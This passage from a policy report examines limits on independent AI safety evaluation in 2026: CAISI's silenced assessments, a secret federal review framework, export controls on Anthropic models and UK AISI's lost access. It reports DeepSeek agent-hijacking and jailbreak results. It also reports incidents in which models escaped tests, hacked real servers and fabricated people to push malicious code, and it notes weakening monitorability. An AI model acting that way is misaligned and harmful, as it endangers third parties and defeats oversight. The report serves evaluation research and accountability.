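CAISI's 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows what the office could publish when it had permission. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best American model won on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

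The security results are more useful to an outside evaluator. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which malicious instructions divert a model from its user's task, much as the hidden text does in the opening example. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

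A bank choosing a model could act on those numbers, and a university could try to reproduce them. But the summary gives the 8% for the American models as a group, so the bank couldn't use it to choose between American suppliers.

The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". The figures may well be right, but the government wants the world to buy American AI, so it had a strong reason to release them. Publishing an equally bad result about an American model that the government was buying would be a harder test of CAISI's independence.

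### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It puts security officials in charge of testing the most capable models. Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA (the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency) and CISA 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework for developers. They must consult the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

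The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. A model that crosses a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

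The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. In the framework's text, the 30 days come before release to those partners, so everyone else may wait longer. News stories often describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

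The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These terms would protect the developer by binding the testers. If they resemble an ordinary nondisclosure agreement, a tester who finds a flaw may need the developer's permission to publish it, even if nothing about it is classified.

The phrase "as appropriate" allows officials to share an assessment with a university but doesn't oblige them to, and the order expressly creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. An assessment that revealed how the benchmark works would presumably be classified as well, so most academics couldn't read it.

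The order also rules out using section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore decline the review, or complete it and release the model over the testers' objections, unless another law stops the release. The Congressional Research Service warned that this voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The benchmark leaves one gap because it covers only cyber capability. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens wouldn't count as covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

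### The end of public reports

About a week after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The story, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials and said the White House had ordered the removal of the May announcement.

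White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the whole administration was working closely together. In her quoted reply, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Some of the unnamed people attributed the instruction to a struggle over who controls model testing. That may be true, but people losing such a struggle are also the most likely to talk to reporters.

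Of the four sources of restriction in the opening section, this one is closest to an informal request. Officials reportedly didn't rely on a contract, a statute or a decision to classify the reports. CAISI is part of the executive branch, so it can't realistically refuse such a request as a university could, particularly after the White House forced out its new director in April, a few days into the job.

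In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI had continued testing, citing two unnamed sources. CAISI's findings could still reach the public through the system cards that developers publish with their models. But Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK's AI Security Institute and none from CAISI. Without a report from CAISI, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing new or privately reported findings that the companies left out.

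### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for developers by the early August deadline and decided not to release it. An unnamed White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) later cited this remark as evidence. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that the order doesn't require publication.

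On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to unnamed sources cited in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that smaller laboratories objected to being left out.

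Most of what is known about the framework's contents also comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Open models are exempt. According to press reports summarized in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the model would be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with a log of who used it and restricted access for the company's own staff.

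Restricting the company's staff could protect the model from theft and might also stop someone from quietly changing it during the tests. But it could make the tests worse if the people who know the model best can't help the testers when something odd happens.

The framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents a model causes before its release, according to sources cited in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The sources also said the companies had earlier marked up a draft but were essentially relying on memory for the framework's terms.

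CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but the public did not have the reviewers' opinion of the model.

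On 3 August, five Democratic senators requested an unclassified explanation of how the administration limits access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. They also wanted a public framework based in statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That month, members of Congress also began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators wrote in October to ask how much influence industry had over the framework.

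### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It also asked for records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same executive order created. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

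In its complaint, the group asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' identities and how officials decide who gets access, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. The memorandum argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking and contains nothing to suggest that the framework should be classified.

In September the two sides reached an agreement on producing the records, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reviewed the index that the government has to provide when it withholds records.

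| Withheld record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, June to September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The exemption claims look weakest for the framework itself. Exemption 1 protects only information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Claiming it is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, unless the official was wrong or somebody classified the document later. Letting companies mark up a classified draft would also be odd, though possible if the readers had clearances. For Exemption 3, the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015,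 which mainly protects threat information that companies share with the government. It isn't obvious why the act would cover rules that officials wrote.

The government has a better argument for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says the names come from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence, and a developer could reasonably object to revealing its customers to rivals. An attacker might also want to know which firms have early access to a powerful hacking tool. But neither concern justifies withholding the criteria for choosing the partners.

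As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

### The arguments over secrecy

The administration has given its reasons mostly piecemeal. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House has argued parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. In the lawsuit, the White House added that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security.

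Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a critic of the order, gives a clearer reason for classifying the benchmark than the officials do. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she writes that classification keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If the tests look for 20 kinds of attack, an adversary who has the list will work on a kind that isn't on it. A published threshold would also let a developer tune a model to score just below it.

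CAISI's access to models may also depend on confidentiality. The agreements are voluntary, and a company might stop lending CAISI models without safeguards if it expected the results to become public.

Hickok objects that the secrecy goes much further than the tests. Companies that take part will presumably learn how their own models scored, but academics, journalists and smaller developers can't find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO. Regulators of drugs and vehicles, by contrast, publish criteria or keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually examine. She also worries that an intelligence agency will help decide which organisations get the best models first, and that foreign customers won't trust the NSA to certify AI systems.

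Protect Democracy adds that a company left out of the framework can't know why, and that a court can't review a decision it can't identify. The senators wrote that foreign customers may turn to Chinese models if access to American ones depends on a "black-box" process. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology.

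The secrecy also hinders other evaluators. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that people working on this kind of failure can't know whether the government's review tests for it. They may spend months building a test that the NSA already has, or wrongly assume that it has one.

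The argument that publication helps adversaries is sound for the test questions, the detection methods and probably the exact threshold, but not for results in general. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used some private benchmarks it had built with universities and other agencies, and still published the scores. It could do the same for an American model once the developer had released it and fixed the worst flaws. Some scores would still reveal too much, such as one showing that a model on sale can break into a particular kind of power-station controller. That would justify withholding those particular scores, but the reported instruction in June covered every assessment.

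### Is CAISI an independent evaluator?

CAISI has most of what an evaluator needs. Its access to unreleased models is excellent, though this depends on the developers' goodwill. It should also have good information about the models, since the agreements support information-sharing and its staff can combine what a company tells them with what other agencies know.

It also has a small but skilled staff. Transformer reported in July that the technical staff were widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. Its budget for the year was about $15 million, including a loan, while its British counterpart had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The director who took over after the April dismissal resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

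CAISI lacks the freedom to publish its findings. Suppose its testers found the hidden-text flaw in a model due for release next month. They could tell the developer and other agencies. Under the reported instruction, they couldn't publish a warning for the hospitals and banks that planned to use the model, or a report for other researchers to check. CAISI would also have no legal power to stop the release, so it would depend heavily on publicity to make the developer listen.

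CAISI doesn't answer to AI developers, but it is part of a government that buys their models. A report that one of those models was unsafe would embarrass the government as well as the developer. CAISI's place in a standards agency used to put some distance between its testers and the White House, but that distance may be shrinking. On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two unnamed former officials as saying that officials at the centre, now renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

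Critics told the Associated Press they feared that politics would shape the findings or officials would soften them to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because in the summer CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the government's decisions about the newest models. But even with more influence over the president, CAISI would still be an adviser. As long as it can't publish, it isn't an independent evaluator for this report's purposes, however good its tests are.

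The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress in July, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the office harder to sideline, but it would not be independent unless Congress also gave it the right to publish unclassified results without asking the White House first.

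## What happened when foreign nationals and foreign testers lost access to frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced AI models. In September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI, informally, not to give new models to the British government's testers until American officials had examined them. Neither restriction came from a contract clause, but both show how safety testing is affected when access depends on nationality, on a much larger scale than in any university contract.

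### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and it was available to fewer users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards by attacking them before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

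Then a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

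The order also covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so that night it turned both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

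Anthropic described the order as covering any "foreign national", but Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents. Anthropic red-teamers with green cards could therefore probably continue their work, if the company could identify them in time.

The 26 June letter restored access only partially. Mayer Brown's summary indicates that the letter made no exemptions for Fable, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use the version with fewer safeguards but not the public version, whose safeguards the government was worried about.

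### The legal basis and the objections

Commerce usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. Here it used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick also cited an export regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of something reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

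Reuters reported that Lutnick cited the danger of diversion in his letter, while Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if he named the danger without explaining why these models posed it. Anthropic also complained that the letter had no specifics.

Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of diversion to Russian spies had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the firm says it is unprecedented to use that risk to justify a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

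They also question whether the models count as "technology", since Lutnick didn't identify any item whose development, production or use requires them. The order also treated remote use of a model as a release, contrary to Commerce's published advice. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. Commerce withdrew the order soon afterwards, so a court may never settle the question.

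Anthropic objected mainly that the recall was disproportionate. It said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. It also said that no developer's safeguards are perfect, so new releases would essentially stop if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

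Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an incentive to call the problem minor. Anthropic's view has some support from a letter in which more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The administration didn't comment on its reasons at the time.

A tester with no stake in either side could have helped settle this. UK AISI was an obvious candidate because it already knew Fable's safeguards, but giving its staff access now required a US licence. The restriction was aimed at foreigners, but American testers outside the government lost access too, because Anthropic had responded by turning the model off for all users.

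### The autumn exclusions

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that UK AISI hadn't received it. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

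UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV Profit. Some British officials suspected a request from Washington but couldn't confirm it, according to an account of the *Financial Times* story in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, but a week earlier it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

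Anthropic kept the model from everyone outside the country, so the exclusion doesn't look like revenge on UK AISI for its August report on bad behaviour by Mythos 5. A government request would explain it better, and so would Anthropic's caution after the June order.

There is more evidence of a request about the next models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September. Politico reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and defended it by saying "they're American companies". Neither company had replied to ITPro's request for confirmation when ITPro published its story.

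The official's claim seems to conflict with UK AISI's pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. Both could be true if the US government had finished reviewing Astra first. OpenAI did submit the model for that review.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to Rozen at Reuters. Spokespeople for President Trump and the two companies didn't immediately comment. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain would be able to test the most powerful models before release. He credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

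In a December letter to Byrne's committee, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote on the company's behalf that it valued its work with UK AISI and looked forward to continuing it. The letter was about another subject and didn't explain the exclusion.

### The gap in testing

| Model | Who lost access | When | What supports this |
|---|---|---|---|
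| Fable 5 | All users | 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic's own statements |
| Mythos 5 | All users | 12 June to 26 June for listed partners and Anthropic's foreign staff; the order ended on 30 June | Anthropic's statements and Lutnick's letters |
| Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI and all other organisations outside the US | From before the 1 September release; Britain announced the change in policy on 12 October | The UK AISI director's letter; the reason is unknown |
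| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | UK AISI, before release | Until at least the 22 September launch | Press reports citing unnamed people |

If the reports are right, four new models came out in three weeks without a pre-release test by UK AISI. The October reversal came too late for UK AISI to test them before release.

The loss was probably greatest for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic gave it only to approved American organisations. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can test it as an ordinary customer, although with the safeguards on. It couldn't do that with Mythos 5.1.

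The June order disrupted UK AISI's testing less. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of very few organisations that had been able to use the two models before their launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order therefore interrupted any follow-up work but not the pre-launch tests.

American organisations tested Mythos 5.1 in the institute's absence, and US officials were supposed to test the September models. Those tests may have been as good as the institute's. But CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its assessments, on instructions from the White House, so the public was less likely to learn the results. Replacing a tester that publishes with one that doesn't also leaves American users, such as a hospital choosing a model, with less information.

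The June order may have left some evaluators on Anthropic's staff without work, but this is unclear. In its statement, Anthropic confirmed that the order covered its foreign employees but didn't say how many it has, how many of them test models, or whether they stopped. They could have worked on other Anthropic models, which the order didn't cover. If they did stop testing Mythos and Fable, they lost two weeks on Mythos and 18 days on Fable, which is long enough to matter just after a launch.

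### What UK AISI found when it had access

The institute's work on Mythos 5 gives some idea of what could be lost when a test is missed. In July it gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, using seven models and 122 runs. It deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. An ordinary customer couldn't have run the same test, but the institute could because the companies treat it as a trusted partner.

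On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found that the actions caused no real-world harm, but said harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

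Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

Those aren't reliable rates for either model. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go out of bounds to solve the challenge, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

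The institute acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that it hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing. It also said it planned an outside review by the evaluation group METR.

In October the institute published a follow-up on why the model had behaved this way, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

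Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought nobody was real. A developer might otherwise dismiss the attack for that reason. This advice is useful to every evaluator, and the institute could give it only because it had access to the model and was free to publish.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests. It reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Such a trend is hard to follow if the tester misses several models in a row.

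None of this proves that UK AISI would have found something important in Mythos 5.1. The July findings were partly accidental and came from a test of a model that had already been released. But the institute had found serious problems in the previous version, so it had good reason to examine the next one.

### Who should test first?

There are better reasons to make the British wait than the senior official's weak argument that these are American companies. Every extra organisation that holds an unreleased model with its filters off is another place from which someone could steal access. If the model can find unknown flaws in software, American agencies will want to fix their own systems before others learn of the flaws. The July incident also shows that a tester can itself cause trouble.

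That last point doesn't favour American testers, however, because good containment depends on how a laboratory sets up its tests rather than on its staff's nationality. ITPro reported that Anthropic had admitted its own agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations.

The British government replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders", according to a Cabinet Office statement quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. British officials also worried about falling behind economically. After the June order, the European Commission called security a shared problem and said measures shouldn't discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI,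 argued for common standards on who gets access to frontier models, how and when, because each developer currently decides case by case.

How much an ally loses when American officials test first depends largely on the release date. Suppose a model is ready on 1 March, American officials take 30 days to test it, and the developer launches it on 31 March. A British tester who has to wait for the Americans to finish has no time to test it before launch. The ally loses little if the developer waits another two weeks, or if the two governments test at the same time. Both governments worked on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so testing in parallel is clearly possible.

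The security arguments therefore support a short list of carefully vetted testers, but they don't justify leaving UK AISI off it. The institute already handles models with their filters off, and the US government shares secrets with Britain that are far more sensitive than these models.

Around the start of December, the British prime minister offered the institute's expertise to other countries and called for independent experts to check developers' work, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The value of that offer depends on the institute's access to frontier models, which American officials can ask developers to withdraw again.

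### Nationality limits in contracts

These episodes don't show how often contract clauses exclude foreign evaluators or how much testing is lost as a result. A clause binds only the people who sign the contract or a subcontract, while Lutnick's order applied to a model with hundreds of millions of users. A university can check the immigration status of a six-person team in an afternoon, so it would have much less reason to exclude the team's American members too.

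The difficulty of sorting people by nationality does carry over to larger projects. A company whose government contract bars foreign nationals may find it cheaper to cancel a red-teaming exercise with hundreds of outside testers on a shared platform than to check everyone. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that foreign staff can use a restricted model indirectly, through software that automatically passes requests to it. An evaluator that uses one model to grade another's answers could have the same problem.

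A restriction in a contract would probably be harder to get out of than one imposed by the order. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily in the first days after the order, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. UK AISI had a minister to lobby for it. A doctoral student whom a contract clause keeps off a project would have only a contracting officer to ask, and that officer may have no deadline for answering.

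Contracts could borrow one idea from the 26 June letter, which is to approve whole organisations. Lutnick let all foreign employees of the listed organisations use Mythos 5, without the individual vetting that the Army Corps of Engineers clause requires. The government did this for a model it had barred to every foreigner two weeks earlier, so an agency could probably give a similar approval to a university team testing an office chatbot.

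## How often do government terms block evaluation, and how do they compare with company restrictions?

There seems to be no public count of how often government contract terms have stopped someone from testing an AI system or reporting the results. The closest figures come from two surveys of American universities, covering 2003–04 and 2007. They record how often restrictive clauses appeared in research awards and how the universities responded.

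### The university surveys

In August 2003 two university associations, AAU and COGR, set up a task force of 20 institutions, including MIT, Stanford and Georgia Tech. Until February 2004, each institution reported any limit a sponsor proposed on publication or on foreign nationals, and how the negotiation ended. The task force received 180 reports and analysed 138. It left out classified contracts, non-research work, and projects that companies or foundations funded with their own money. The same 20 universities repeated the survey for the second half of 2007.

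| | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive clauses analysed | 138 | 180 |
| Publication restrictions | 105 | 91 |
| Of these, the defence disclosure clause | 47 | 44 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Export-control and other terms | 4 | 63 |
| Accepted as written | 40 | 38 |
| Renegotiated | 60 | 84 |
| Award refused | 15 | 16 |
| Still pending | 23 | 42 |

Most of the growth came from export-control and other new kinds of terms. Excluding pending cases, the universities renegotiated 52% of the clauses in the first survey and 61% in the second. They refused the award in about one case in eight.

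Universities in the first survey said that limits on foreign nationals were harder to negotiate away than limits on publication. This is consistent with the second survey, in which five of the 20 foreign-national limits that universities had settled by May 2008 ended in a refused award, compared with seven of the 72 publication restrictions.

Even a successful negotiation could take too long. Of the 74 cases with timings in the first survey, 55 took more than a month and 22 took more than three months, the full length of the red-teaming project in the opening example.

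In one case, a university told its industrial partner in the proposal that it couldn't accept limits on publication or foreign nationals, but the award included both. The two sides spent seven months agreeing on a substitute for the disclosure clause. The Defense Department then told the company that no foreign nationals could work on the programme. When the task force reported, the university was likely to turn down the subcontract, which was worth millions of dollars.

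The disclosure clause, which requires a contracting officer's approval before any release, mostly reached universities through companies. In the first survey, 31 of 47 instances came through defence contractors, and in the second, 37 of 44. The AAU/COGR Task Force found that three universities accounted for all 11 acceptances in 2007. All three had secure facilities and policies that allowed such restrictions. A small evaluation nonprofit would have neither, and would probably have less bargaining power than Stanford.

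By 2007 restrictive terms had also spread to grants. One State Department grant required a university to give 45 days' notice before releasing findings that might have "adverse effects on the public or the Federal agency". A safety evaluator's most important findings would nearly always fit that description. The university negotiated a change. According to the survey's report, a federal court had already ruled that almost identical wording in a health department grant was unconstitutional.

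### What the surveys leave out

The surveys counted clauses but didn't record what happened after a university accepted one, so a contracting officer might have approved every paper or none. They also didn't give the total number of awards the universities received, so readers can't calculate what share had restrictions.

The counts depended heavily on who was counting. In 2007 the University of Maryland reported 33 clauses and Texas A&M reported none. Task force members disagreed about whether one DARPA clause was a problem. The report acknowledged that universities may not have reported clauses they found acceptable, which would make refusals and renegotiations look more common than they were. The associations were also campaigning to remove these clauses, but they published enough detail for readers to check their totals.

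Duke University's counts are also hard to interpret. Duke used to see about one contract a year that required review before publication, then saw four in the months after the attacks of September 2001, according to Brickley's *Contract conflicts*. In the second half of 2007, Duke reported 15 restrictive clauses of all kinds. Some of that increase was probably real, but by then Duke was also looking for such clauses.

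Neither survey was about AI, and even the newer one is nearly 20 years old. Since then, the Defense Department has issued its 2008 and 2010 instructions protecting fundamental research and rewritten the disclosure clause to exempt such research. These changes should have reduced the problem at universities, but they would have done less for nonprofits and testing companies, which the surveys didn't cover.

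### Evidence from AI projects

There is little public evidence of how often government terms block AI evaluation. No well-documented case has come to light in which a contracting officer used a publication clause to block a paper on the safety of an AI model. There is also no public list of evaluators who turned down government money over such terms, or of foreign researchers who lost their places on AI testing teams. The published rules of DARPA's SABER programme exclude students on visas, but the number who would otherwise have joined can't be determined from them.

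In the best-known case of an unpublished evaluation, the government itself withheld the report. In October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Participants tested Meta's Llama model and three commercial products, and found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, including by leaking private data. They also found weaknesses in NIST's own guidance on AI risks. The report was ready near the end of the Biden administration, but NIST never released it, according to MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), reportedly because it might conflict with the new administration's policies. NIST controlled the report, so a different contract wouldn't have led to its release.

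Few cases would become public even if they were common. The defence disclosure clause covers any unclassified information about the contract, which arguably includes an officer's refusal to allow publication, so a team that complained publicly could breach the clause. A university that declines an award has little reason to announce it, and a student left off a project may never know why. Researchers can also leave a sensitive result out of a draft before anyone asks them to. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the clauses do no harm, though it isn't evidence that they do.

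### How many researchers could a nationality limit exclude?

MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top-tier researchers at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. At those rates, about four members of a typical six-person team would have a foreign first degree.

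A contract could not necessarily exclude four of them, because the study used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin and didn't measure birthplace, citizenship or immigration status. Some of these researchers have since become citizens, and others are permanent residents, whom only some contracts would exclude. The data are also four years old and cover people who publish at one conference, not professional red-teamers. Still, they suggest that a citizens-only rule would exclude a large share of the people best able to do the work.

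### Company restrictions

AI developers can restrict the same four things an evaluator needs: access, information, skilled people and freedom to report. An outside team that tests a public model has to accept the developer's terms of service, which typically forbid trying to bypass safeguards. The developer can suspend a red team's accounts if it mistakes the team for criminals. Researchers also worry about legal action.

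In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith. That promise would protect the team in the opening example while it looked for the hidden-text flaw, but it wouldn't give the team access to an unreleased model or the company's records.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same researchers, called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers, and a way to send reports to everyone affected, including other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

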